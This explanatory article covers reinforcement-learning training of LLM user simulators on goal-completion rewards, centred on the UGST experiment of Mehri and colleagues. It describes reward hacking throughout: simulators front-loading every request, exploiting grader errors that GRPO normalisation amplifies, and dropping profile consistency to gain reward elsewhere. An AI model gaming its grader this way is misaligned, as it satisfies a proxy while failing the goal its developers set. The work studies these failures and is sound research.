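# Training user simulators with reinforcement learning on goal-completion rewards, and how they learn to satisfy the reward instead of the goal

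## User simulators, goal rewards and group-relative training

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an assistant or customer-service system, called the agent. Developers build simulators because conversations with real people are slow and costly to collect. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes their main uses as testing agents, producing example conversations for agents to imitate, and playing the customer while an agent learns by trial and error. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds social science research, where simulated people could stand in for real ones.

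The simulator's assigned goal is a written brief. Suppose a customer has bought headphones and a jacket online. The brief tells the simulator to return the headphones, exchange the jacket for a larger size, and refuse store credit if the agent offers it. A brief can also contain facts about the customer (name, postcode, order number), preferences, and rules of behaviour, such as sharing little personal information. Each part that can be checked separately is a sub-goal. The agent can't see the brief and has to learn what the customer wants from the conversation.

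Since 2025 researchers have trained such simulators with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The reward usually comes from another language model, the training grader, which gives a goal-completion reward based on whether the simulator pursued or respected its sub-goals. Researchers use this reward as a proxy for how closely the simulated customer behaves like a real customer with the same errand, but it may become less accurate once a model trains against it.

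### When the simulated customer loses the brief

Without special training, language models are unreliable at simulating users. Mehri and colleagues read about fifty conversations in which two small open models played users, and sorted the failures. The largest group, 33%, was confusion, such as asking to return two items when told to return one and exchange the other. In another 23%, the simulator contradicted its instructions, for instance by inventing credit card details that the instructions said the user did not have. The rest were conversations that ended too early or never ended (21%), conversations that ran out of turns (12%), and fixation on one part of the goal (11%).

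Benchmarks in this field often score an agent by the state of the shop's database when the conversation ends. In the example of the headphones and the jacket, if the simulator asks to return both items and the agent does so, the database shows two returns where the test expects a return and an exchange. The agent fails even though it did exactly what the customer asked. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) make the same point about simulators that omit requirements in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. Simulator errors can also inflate the agent's score. A simulator that reveals its constraints too soon, or makes up a helpful detail, can lead a weak agent to a success it would not have had with a real customer. For this reason, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, treat the agent's task success rate as only an auxiliary measure of a simulator's quality.

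In training, the same false verdict also changes the agent's behavior. An agent that complied with the mistaken request for two returns gets a low reward, and the update makes it a little less likely to comply with plain requests. If the simulator gives in and takes the store credit, the agent instead learns that pressing people to accept store credit closes the case.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, two annotators reviewed each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both sides. They found simulator errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. The errors made the task impossible to complete in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. In the telecom part, where the simulated user operates a mock phone through a fixed set of tools, 16% of conversations had errors and 6% had errors that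 made the task impossible. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, found task-critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports errors that changed the result in 18% to 52% of conversations, depending on which models played the two sides.

These numbers are hard to compare directly because the *J-tau* figures come from a model acting as judge and the others from people, the languages differ, and the retail figure is based on 50 conversations. The comparison within *J-tau* is more informative. With the same agent (GLM-5.2) and the same judge, changing only the simulator raised the share of result-changing errors from 24% to 50%. So the problem can be small in a well-built test with a strong simulator, but it can also be large enough to obscure the differences between agents that the test is meant to measure.

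### Simulators before 2025

The older way to keep a simulated user on task was to write its rules by hand. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal consisted of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda was a stack of things still to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. The simulated user took its next move from the top of the stack, and if the system misheard "beer" as "wine", a correction went on top. When 40 people tried a dialogue system trained against this simulator, 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%) ended with a correct venue. The simulated user could not lose track of what it still had to say, but it communicated in coded acts rather than sentences and covered only one narrow domain. Liu,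 Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking*, replaced the rules with a learned simulator built on GPT-2, an early language model, which also tracked which parts of the goal remained open. Dialogue systems trained against it did better in automatic and human evaluations than those trained against an agenda-based simulator.

Larger models then made it possible to skip the engineering and paste the brief into a prompt. Gul and colleagues call this the most common method today. Prompted assistants mostly stay on task but write like assistants, in polished and exhaustive messages. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, in this case the messages of real users. The resulting simulator sounds more like a person but strays from the brief more often. Goal-completion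 rewards are an attempt to make simulators follow the brief again, and an older experiment suggests what might be lost in the process.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues used a similar method to train negotiation agents rather than user simulators. Two parties divide a few books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the items, and its score is the total value of what it gets. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised against another model for points. When both models kept learning, their language drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze the partner and added one round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates. The resulting model still predicted human messages slightly worse than one trained only by imitation (perplexity 5.86 against 5.47, where lower is better).

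The strongest version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, reached a deal in 94% of negotiations with the simulated partner but 57% with people. People had reached a deal with each other 80% of the time. The model's habit of rephrasing the same demand turn after turn worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. The score was simple arithmetic, with no grader to fool, so the weakness exploited through training was in the simulated partner.

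### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most of the recent simulators learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt.

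Say the prompt contains the customer's brief and the conversation so far, and the agent has just offered store credit for the headphones. The model being trained writes a group of alternative replies. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; work on user simulators makes do with fewer, four in the case of Wang and colleagues and eight in that of Gul and colleagues. The training grader gives each reply a reward. The procedure then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

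$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th reply in the group, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage of reply $i$. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply gets that same advantage.

Suppose one of four replies refuses the credit and asks for a refund to the original card (reward 1), two dodge the question (0.5 each), and one accepts the credit (0). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the refusal more likely and the acceptance less likely, while the two evasive replies have no effect.

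Dividing by the standard deviation means that rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would have produced the same advantages. Once the simulator has learned to refuse store credit every time, the real differences between replies shrink, and any small preference the grader still has, such as for longer replies, produces advantages as large as the real differences once did. If all the rewards in a group are identical, there is nothing to learn from, so Zheng and colleagues discard such groups and sample more. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), on training models to reason, applies a similar filter, keeping only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

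The procedure then changes the model's weights so as to increase the following quantity for each token. It averages the quantity over the tokens of a reply, then over the replies in the group, then over prompts:

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. It starts at 1 and changes during training. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that researchers choose in advance. Clipping limits how much one batch of replies can change the model. Once a token in a good reply is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective, and neither does making a token in a bad reply even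 less likely once it is less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as before.

The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the simulator near its starting point, roughly as interleaved imitation did for Lewis and colleagues, but it penalizes movement whether or not the simulator improves. Later work has also weakened or dropped it. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, Gul and colleagues set it to 0.001, and both *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave the penalty out. That may do little harm in mathematics, where a correct solution can read oddly and still be useful. How a user simulator speaks matters, though, and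 when the penalty is weak or absent, the reward has to preserve its manner of speaking.

### One reward per message or per conversation

In GRPO, a response can be a single message or a whole conversation. Mehri and colleagues reward the simulator for each message, based on which kinds of sub-goal it pursues or respects. Gul and colleagues have the simulator play out whole conversations from the same brief and give each conversation one reward.

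The choice determines which messages get credit or blame. For example, in one of eight full conversations, the customer might return the headphones, exchange the jacket and accept store credit along the way. If the other seven did worse overall, this conversation has a positive advantage, and everything the simulator wrote in it becomes more likely, including the acceptance of store credit. Zheng and colleagues object to relying on final success because the simulator can break its instructions, still reach a successful end state and collect the reward. They add that the method wastes good messages from conversations that failed for some other reason. The comparison is also noisy, because the conversations in a group diverge after the first message and the agent causes part of the difference in reward.

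Per-message rewards avoid much of this because all the replies in a group answer the same store-credit offer, so the grader can compare them directly. However, they are poor at catching omissions. If the customer doesn't mention the jacket in the second message, that is a failure only if they still haven't mentioned it when the conversation ends. Rewarding each message for advancing tasks also gives the simulator an incentive to mention every task in every message. A conversation-level reward can create a similar incentive. It gives the same credit for a requirement stated early or late, but when turns are limited, stating it early is safer. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator can reach perfect coverage of its goal by unnaturally putting everything into the first message.

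### Where reward and goal come apart

A simulator can score well and still be a bad customer for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

One problem is grader error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with rewards from a checklist. They compared each training grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models that took no part in training. The weaker of the two training graders, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical checklist items and 76% of science ones; the stronger agreed on 92% of both. The most common mistake was to mark an item with two requirements as met when the response met only one. In the shop example, a grader with this weakness might tick off "exchange the jacket and refuse store credit" when the customer had only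 asked for the exchange. Using a better grader helps, as does testing the finished simulator with a different grader from the one used in training.

Omitting part of the goal from the reward is a separate problem, because it can occur even when every verdict is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, and the grader checks only the last pair. It always judges that pair correctly, but an answer with five wrong pairs and a correct last pair earns the same reward as a fully correct answer. A reward for the simulated customer that counts completed tasks but does not penalize inventing an order number has the same problem. Stronger graders do not fix it. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, even with the better training grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained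 model, while judges without it preferred the original. Fixing the omission means adding a term to the reward, which is possible only after someone notices what is missing.

Even if the grader never errs and the reward covers every line of the assigned goal, a simulator can follow its brief without behaving like a real customer. It might open with one paragraph that gives its name and order number, asks for the return and the exchange, and says it will not take store credit. Few customers write like that, because few think of store credit before someone offers it. Gul and colleagues measured this habit, called front-loading, and found that the first message conveyed 56% of the user's goal in real conversations with chatbots, compared with 70% to 77% when prompted assistants played the user. A brief lists what the customer wants but leaves out most of how people go about getting it: the pacing,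 the half-finished requests, and the details they supply only when asked. Together with phrasing, these make up naturalness, the resemblance to real users.

This gap is the hardest to close with better instructions. One could add "reveal your requests gradually" to the brief, but a simulator could comply by giving one fact per message, as if filling in a form. Wang and colleagues also note that the same person in the same situation could say many different things, so there is no single correct reply for a grader to look up. The missing information has to come from records of real users.

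### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure. Formal work distinguishes the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which captures what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies (rules that choose actions with some probability), a proxy that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. The result shows that hacking is possible, but not that a particular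 training run starting from a sensible model will lead to it. The paper also finds exceptions when the set of policies is finite.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold for "poor performance" in reward hacking at the true reward of the model before training. By that definition, a user simulator has hacked its reward only if it plays a customer less well than it did before reinforcement learning. Researchers usually use the term more loosely, and will call front-loading a hack even if the simulator has improved on balance.

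Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in reward come with losses in the intended quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured the effect, treats it as a special case of reward hacking and connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Under the stricter threshold for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, a run can over-optimise without reward hacking. Suppose a simulator's true quality starts at 60, climbs to 75, and then slips to 68 while the reward keeps rising. The run has over-optimised, but it doesn't meet the stricter threshold because the simulator is still better than it was at the start. The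 decline from 75 to 68 would not be visible in the training reward alone, which rises throughout.

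## Rewarding tracked goal states: the experiment of Mehri and colleagues

Rewarding a simulator for pursuing its goal requires a record of which parts of the goal are still open. Mehri and colleagues keep that record with User Goal State Tracking (UGST), a procedure they presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions. They used it first to remind simulators of their progress during a conversation, then to produce examples for imitation, and finally to compute a reward for reinforcement learning. They report scores after every stage, separately for each kind of sub-goal, so readers can see which changes came with the reward and which came earlier.

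Mehri and colleagues found that a third of the failures in untrained simulators came from confusion about the task, and nearly a quarter from contradicting the brief. A running record could plausibly prevent both. Another third were conversations that ended at the wrong time or ran out of turns, which the training method is less suited to fixing.

### From the brief to a goal state

GPT-4o first splits each brief into sub-goals and sorts them into five categories. For the customer with the headphones and the jacket, the return and the exchange are task objectives. The larger size and the refusal of store credit are requirements, which are conditions attached to a task. A wish for the jacket in navy would be a preference. Rules that hold for the whole conversation, such as sharing little personal information, form the user policy, and facts about who the customer is form the user profile.

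After every turn a grader, the open model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the conversation and updates the status of each sub-goal. Profile facts, policy rules and preferences are either aligned or misaligned. Tasks and requirements can be attempted or complete, and both count as success. Counting attempts is reasonable because the agent may be the one who fails. A customer who asks for a larger jacket has done their part even if the shop has none. Violations of the profile or the policy are irreversible, so if a customer breaks a rule by reading out a phone number, that rule stays broken until the end. A simulator's score in a category is the share of sub-goals in it that have a successful status at the end of the conversation.

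These rules make some categories much harder than others. A task is complete if one message in the conversation achieves it, while a policy rule is satisfied only if no message violates it. Suppose a simulator writes ten messages and has a 30% chance of bringing up the jacket in each. It will bring up the jacket at least once in 97% of conversations. If it has a 5% chance per message of contradicting its profile, it will stay consistent with the profile through all ten messages in only 60% of conversations.

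The grader's instructions offset this a little. For profile facts, the grader should lean towards "aligned" unless there is a clear contradiction or an obvious missed opportunity, because most turns don't give the customer a chance to show who they are.

### Reminders, then imitation

Mehri and colleagues tested their simulators against an agent built on GPT-4o mini, in conversations of up to ten turns. One set of 115 goals came from the retail part of *τ-Bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. They built the second set, MultiWOZ Challenge, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already succeeded on over 95% of the goals in MultiWOZ, an older dataset of conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. The new set has 150 goals, each with a profile, a policy and several tasks. Some tasks are impossible because the requested hotel or train isn't in the database. Others are conditional. For example,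 the user has to look for a cheap swimming pool and, if it turns out to be in the east, look for a different one in the west.

The simplest use of UGST, inference-time steering, needs no training. Before each message, the simulator receives the current goal state, which shows what remains to be done. This raised the average score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 87.5% to 89.3% on Retail and from 83.3% to 84.7% on MultiWOZ Challenge. But the score of Gemma-3-27B fell from 83.0% to 73.9% on MultiWOZ Challenge.

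As a control, Mehri and colleagues repeated the brief before each message without any record of progress. On these two datasets, the full goal state scored higher than this plain reminder in seven of ten comparisons, mostly by one or two points. But for Llama-3.1-8B on MultiWOZ Challenge, the plain reminder scored higher (78.5% against 71.6%). So tracking progress helps the largest models, but a smaller one may do worse with a long list of statuses than with the original instructions.

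Steering also takes a lot of compute, because a 72-billion-parameter grader has to run after every turn. The next stage therefore taught small models to track their own progress. Llama-3.3-70B, with steering, played the customer in 1,000 conversations, 500 from Retail training goals and 500 from newly generated MultiWOZ goals. Before each message, it wrote short reasoning about what it had achieved, what was left, and how to stay within its profile and policy. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the message through supervised fine-tuning. After that, they worked from the brief and the conversation alone.

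Even with steering, Llama-3.3-70B, the model being imitated, followed only 59% of policy rules on Retail and 64% on MultiWOZ Challenge, so simulators trained on its conversations probably learned some violations too. This is one reason to add reinforcement learning after imitation, since a reward can favour replies better than Llama's.

### Five checks per message

For reinforcement learning, the grader asks five yes-or-no questions about each message. Is it consistent with the profile? Does it follow the policy? Does it attempt or complete a task? Does it do the same for a requirement? Does it respect the preferences? The reward is

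$$R(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j\, I_j(u), \qquad \alpha_j = 0.5,$$

where $u$ is the message and $I_j(u)$ is 1 if the answer to question $j$ is yes and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 2.5. The value 0.5 has no effect in itself, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and any weight shared by all five checks cancels out. What matters is that the weights are equal, so that breaking a policy rule costs exactly as much as failing to advance a task.

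Suppose the agent has just offered store credit for the headphones and the simulator writes four replies. In the first, it refuses the credit and asks for a refund to the card, which passes all five checks and gets a reward of 2.5. In the second, it also refuses but volunteers a phone number, which breaks the policy and gets 2.0. In the third, it refuses and adds that any colour of jacket will do, which fails the preference check and also gets 2.0. In the fourth, it accepts the credit and volunteers the phone number, which fails two checks and gets 1.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

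The second reply disclosed a phone number, but its advantage is zero because its reward equals the group's mean. If the other replies had received lower rewards, its advantage would have been positive, and training would have reinforced the disclosure along with the refusal.

Now suppose all four replies are equally good. Each refuses the credit and ignores the preference for navy, so each should score 2.0, but the grader mistakenly marks one as respecting the preference. The rewards are 2.5, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 2.125 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The misgraded reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. One grading error in a tied group thus has more influence than the real difference between the best reply and the rest in the previous example. Mehri and colleagues sampled eight replies per prompt, and in a tied group of that size, the same error gives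 the misgraded reply an advantage of +2.65.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* describes this effect in general terms. As *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) sets it out, the measured gap between a reply and its group's mean is

$$\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j^{*} + (\xi_j - \bar\xi),$$

where $\Delta_j^{*}$ is the true gap, $\xi_j$ is the grader's error on reply $j$ and $\bar\xi$ is the average error in the group. When the errors are about as large as the true gaps, the advantage can have the wrong sign. With a reward made of equally weighted checks, the smallest possible error is always as large as the smallest real difference. One mistaken check can erase a real advantage over another reply, and a second can reverse it.

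Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would soften this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rewards from a learned model of response quality. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. The UGST reward resembles both cases, because it consists of yes-or-no checks answered by a fallible model. It might benefit from the same change, but nobody has shown that it does.

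### Training on the beginnings of conversations

Mehri and colleagues took about 5,000 conversation prefixes from the 1,000 imitation conversations, limited them to 2,048 tokens, and used them as training prompts. For each prefix, the simulator wrote eight possible next messages. The grader scored these messages, and the agent never replied to them. Training ran for 350 steps with a batch size of 16, which is slightly more than one pass through the data if the batch size counts prefixes.

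This arrangement takes little compute because no agent has to run, but the simulator never has to continue from its own earlier messages during training. A steered 70-billion-parameter model wrote the customer's side of the training prefixes, while at test time a much smaller model continues from what it wrote itself. If it has neglected the jacket for five turns, or has already given away the phone number, it is in a situation that was rare in the training prompts.

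The length limit probably makes this worse by removing the late turns of long conversations, where a simulator is most likely to have lost track. None of the five checks covers whether the conversation should end, so a premature goodbye is penalized no more than any other message that makes no progress.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, worked out how such differences can build up over a conversation. Their subject is agents, but the derivation would apply equally to a model playing the customer. They compare the expected total reward of the trained model with that of the model that wrote the histories, and show that the two differ by at most

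$$R_{\max}\,\big(H\,\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\,\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\big).$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\varepsilon_i$ measures how differently the two models choose their reply at turn $i$ (counting from 0), given the same history. Early deviations have larger factors because each one changes the history at every later turn. If the models differ by the same $\varepsilon$ at each of ten turns, the sum is $55\varepsilon$, compared with $10\varepsilon$ without the factors.

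This is an upper bound on the damage and doesn't predict how much will occur. But the more GRPO changes the simulator, the less the simulator's own conversations resemble the ones it trained on. In the experiments of Wang, Yuan and colleagues, agents that learned from their own conversations did better than agents that learned from fixed histories.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) later moved in the same direction with *TRACER*, which names the optimisation of single replies as one of two basic limits of existing simulators. Their simulator plays out whole conversations with a fixed assistant. The reward compares each conversation with a real customer's, based on how the customer's intent rose and fell and where it ended up. On real customer-service sessions, their 7-billion-parameter simulator beat the strongest alternative at predicting whether a customer would leave contact details, by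 11.4 points of F1, which combines precision and recall. *TRACER* also used different data and a different reward from UGST, so it is hard to say how much of that gain came from training on full conversations.

### What improved and what got worse

The table shows the percentage of sub-goals with a successful final status for the two small models that Mehri and colleagues trained. The average gives each category equal weight. "Untrained" models received the brief in their prompt but had no training as simulators. GRPO training started from the SFT models.

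| Dataset and model | Stage | Profile | Policy | Tasks | Requirements | Preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ Challenge, Qwen-2.5-7B | Untrained | 54.7 | 18.0 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 73.5 | 61.3 |
| | SFT | 60.3 | 38.9 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| | GRPO | 51.8 | 34.0 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 93.9 | 75.4 |
| MultiWOZ Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 73.6 | 35.0 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
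| | SFT | 57.1 | 40.1 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 84.3 | 73.7 |
| | GRPO | 59.0 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 80.0 |
| Retail, Qwen-2.5-7B | Untrained | 82.0 | 40.8 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 91.7 | 82.0 |
| | SFT | 85.8 | 43.4 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| | GRPO | 85.5 | 38.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 83.2 |
| Retail, Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 84.8 | 36.8 | 97.1 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 82.8 |
| | SFT | 84.8 | 47.3 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 94.1 | 83.9 |
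| | GRPO | 84.8 | 47.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 85.7 |

The gains were large on MultiWOZ Challenge. Qwen's average rose by 14 points, to the level of Qwen-2.5-72B without steering (75.5%), a model ten times larger. Llama's rose by 7 points but stayed below Llama-3.3-70B (83.3%). After GRPO, both small models attempted nearly every task. Retail had less room for improvement because the untrained models already scored 96% or 97% on tasks, and the averages rose by 1.2 and 2.9 points.

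Profile scores on MultiWOZ Challenge, however, fell from 54.7% before training to 51.8% after it for Qwen, and from 73.6% to 59.0% for Llama. The averages still rose because the other categories gained more. Task and requirement scores rise and fall almost together throughout the table, so the five-category average nearly counts task pursuit twice. The reward can also count it twice, because a message that asks for the jacket in a larger size can pass both the task and requirement checks.

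Both models ended with lower profile scores, but the reward can explain only Qwen's loss. Qwen's score rose by 5.6 points during imitation and then fell by 8.5 during GRPO, which fits a simulator neglecting part of its brief to earn reward elsewhere. Llama's score fell by 16.5 points during imitation, before it had received any reward, and recovered by 1.9 afterwards, so its loss must come from the examples or from fine-tuning itself. The teacher's own steered profile score on MultiWOZ Challenge was 72.6%, slightly below that of untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama had little to learn from the examples about keeping to a profile.

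Policy scores show a similar pattern. Imitation raised them in all four cases, by 21 points for Qwen on MultiWOZ Challenge and by 10.5 for Llama on Retail. GRPO then lowered both of Qwen's scores by about five points, raised one of Llama's by four and left the other unchanged. After all the training, the simulators still broke more than half of their policy rules.

GRPO raised all three scores for pursuing tasks, requirements and preferences, on both datasets and for both models. However, some of the Retail gains only made up for losses during imitation. Qwen's requirements score on Retail ended at 97.9%, below the 99.5% it had before training.

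Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. If each of the 150 MultiWOZ Challenge briefs counts as one yes-or-no outcome, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly six. By that rough measure, Llama's 16.5-point loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's 8.5-point loss is suggestive, and its five-point losses on policy could easily be noise.

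GRPO may have done so little for the profile because violations are rare in any single message. If the simulator from before has a 5% chance of contradicting its profile in each message, two-thirds of groups of eight replies contain no violation, and the profile check then contributes nothing to the replies' advantages. Replies differ much more in whether they advance a task, so most of the training signal comes from those differences. Yet over ten messages, the same 5% chance leads to at least one violation in 40% of conversations. A reply that breaks the profile can also still score higher than the others in its group if it passes two checks that they fail. Mehri and colleagues did not test this explanation. Giving the profile more weight would be one way to test it, and they list the choice of weights as an open question.

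How much the loss matters depends on what the simulator is used for. A profile in MultiWOZ Challenge might describe the customer as a travel blogger who writes about food and festivals. A simulator that leaves out the blog can still test a train-booking agent quite well. The loss matters more when the simulator is meant to represent a particular kind of person.

### How far to trust the grader

Mehri and colleagues name only one model for tracking goal states, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, so the same model almost certainly graded both the training and the final test. Both used the same definitions of success. If that grader tends to credit a task when the simulator merely mentions it, GRPO will teach the simulator to mention tasks, and the final test will count this as progress. The near-perfect task scores could therefore mean that the simulator learned either to pursue its tasks or to produce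 what this grader accepts as an attempt.

Ten graduate-level annotators checked the grader by tracking goal states by hand for 30 conversations, producing 300 annotated states. They agreed with the grader on 85.7% of sub-goal statuses overall. Agreement was highest for profiles (91.7%) and tasks (91.1%), followed by preferences (88.7%), requirements (81.3%) and policy (72.7%). GPT-4o was more reliable at splitting briefs into sub-goals. When checked against 30 lists made by hand, 98% of its sub-goals were correct, it found 96% of the expected sub-goals, and it put 92% in the right category.

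These numbers are respectable for an untrained simulator. They are weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy on a trained one, because the paper describes the 30 conversations only as randomly selected and gives no separate figure for simulators after GRPO. As the simulator learns, it produces more of the messages that the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A grader that matches people on 91% of task statuses in ordinary conversations could therefore match them less often in conversations from a simulator trained to raise its scores, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

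The figures don't show how often the grader was too generous and how often it was too strict when it disagreed with people. If they differ on 9% of task statuses, and the grader was too generous in most of those cases, a task score of 99.7% could correspond to something nearer 90%. If it was too strict as often as too generous, the errors would largely cancel out in the average. The 72.7% figure for policy also doesn't show whether the grader or the people were wrong, because people can reasonably disagree about how to apply a rule such as "share little personal information".

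A grader's errors can also push simulators towards unnatural behaviour. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) used a different automatic check, for whether the simulated user had conveyed everything in the brief. That check marked 10 of 37 simulations as misaligned because the user had left out statements that would have been unnatural to make. These were typically conditional instructions whose condition never came up, such as what to do if a ticket is sold out when the agent has just booked it. MultiWOZ Challenge also contains such conditional tasks. Under the UGST instructions for profiles, a simulator is explicitly not penalised for failing to show a trait it had no occasion to show. If the checks on tasks are less lenient, the reward would favour a simulated customer who announces every contingency in advance.

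BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, provides a partial check that does not involve the grader. Mehri and colleagues used it to compare the simulated customer's messages with the brief. Llama's score rose from 0.819 before training to 0.836 after GRPO, while Qwen's stayed at 0.827, even though its UGST average had risen on every dataset. A rise is ambiguous, because a simulator that repeats the wording of its brief will also score higher. Scoring the finished simulators with another model would give stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues did this with their own retrained version of the method, which used far fewer reinforcement steps, and it scored below plain imitation on all three of their datasets.

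### Naturalness and variety

Mehri and colleagues address the concern that a simulator rewarded for its goal might stop sounding like a person. They report that naturalness and coherence stayed in a similar range through all the stages, and that the language became more varied. They acknowledge that the reward includes neither naturalness nor coherence.

Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which also tracked the goals, gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Coherence hardly changed. Between the untrained model and the end of GRPO, naturalness fell from 4.15 to 4.05 for Qwen and from 4.05 to 3.85 for Llama, the lowest naturalness rating of any model and method tested. Nearly all of Llama's decline came during GRPO (from 4.03 to 3.85), while for Qwen, imitation lowered the rating to 3.87 and GRPO recovered most of the loss. These drops are small, so "no serious damage" is a fair reading of the scores.

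But the scores do not measure how closely the simulator resembles real users. The instructions define naturalness as correct grammar, relevance to the conversation and the user's goal, and a suitable conversational style. A real customer who types "hi wrong size, help?" would lose points for grammar, while a fluent paragraph that covers the whole goal could earn full marks. The coherence rating depends partly on whether the user works consistently towards the goal, so it overlaps with what the simulator was already rewarded for. No one compared the simulated messages with real ones, and neither rating measures how much of the goal the first message reveals. The prompt told the simulator to reveal information gradually, but the reward does not check whether it did.

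The two measures of variety are computed from word counts and need no grader. HDD, which estimates how varied the vocabulary is in a random sample of a fixed number of words, rose from 0.403 to 0.806 for Qwen and from 0.513 to 0.795 for Llama. Most of the increase came from imitation, which raised Qwen to 0.748 and Llama to 0.745. MTLD, which measures how soon a text starts to repeat its words, also rose mainly during imitation, and fell slightly for Llama during GRPO.

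Simulators can use a richer vocabulary without representing a wider range of customers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, models rewarded for unusual word sequences gave an average of 3.59 distinct answers to questions with many possible answers, compared with 5.49 for models rewarded for differences in meaning. In mathematics, the word-based reward led models to switch languages or add remarks about how difficult the problem was. UGST did not reward variety, so its simulators had no incentive to game the measure, but the experiment shows that varied wording does not guarantee varied content.

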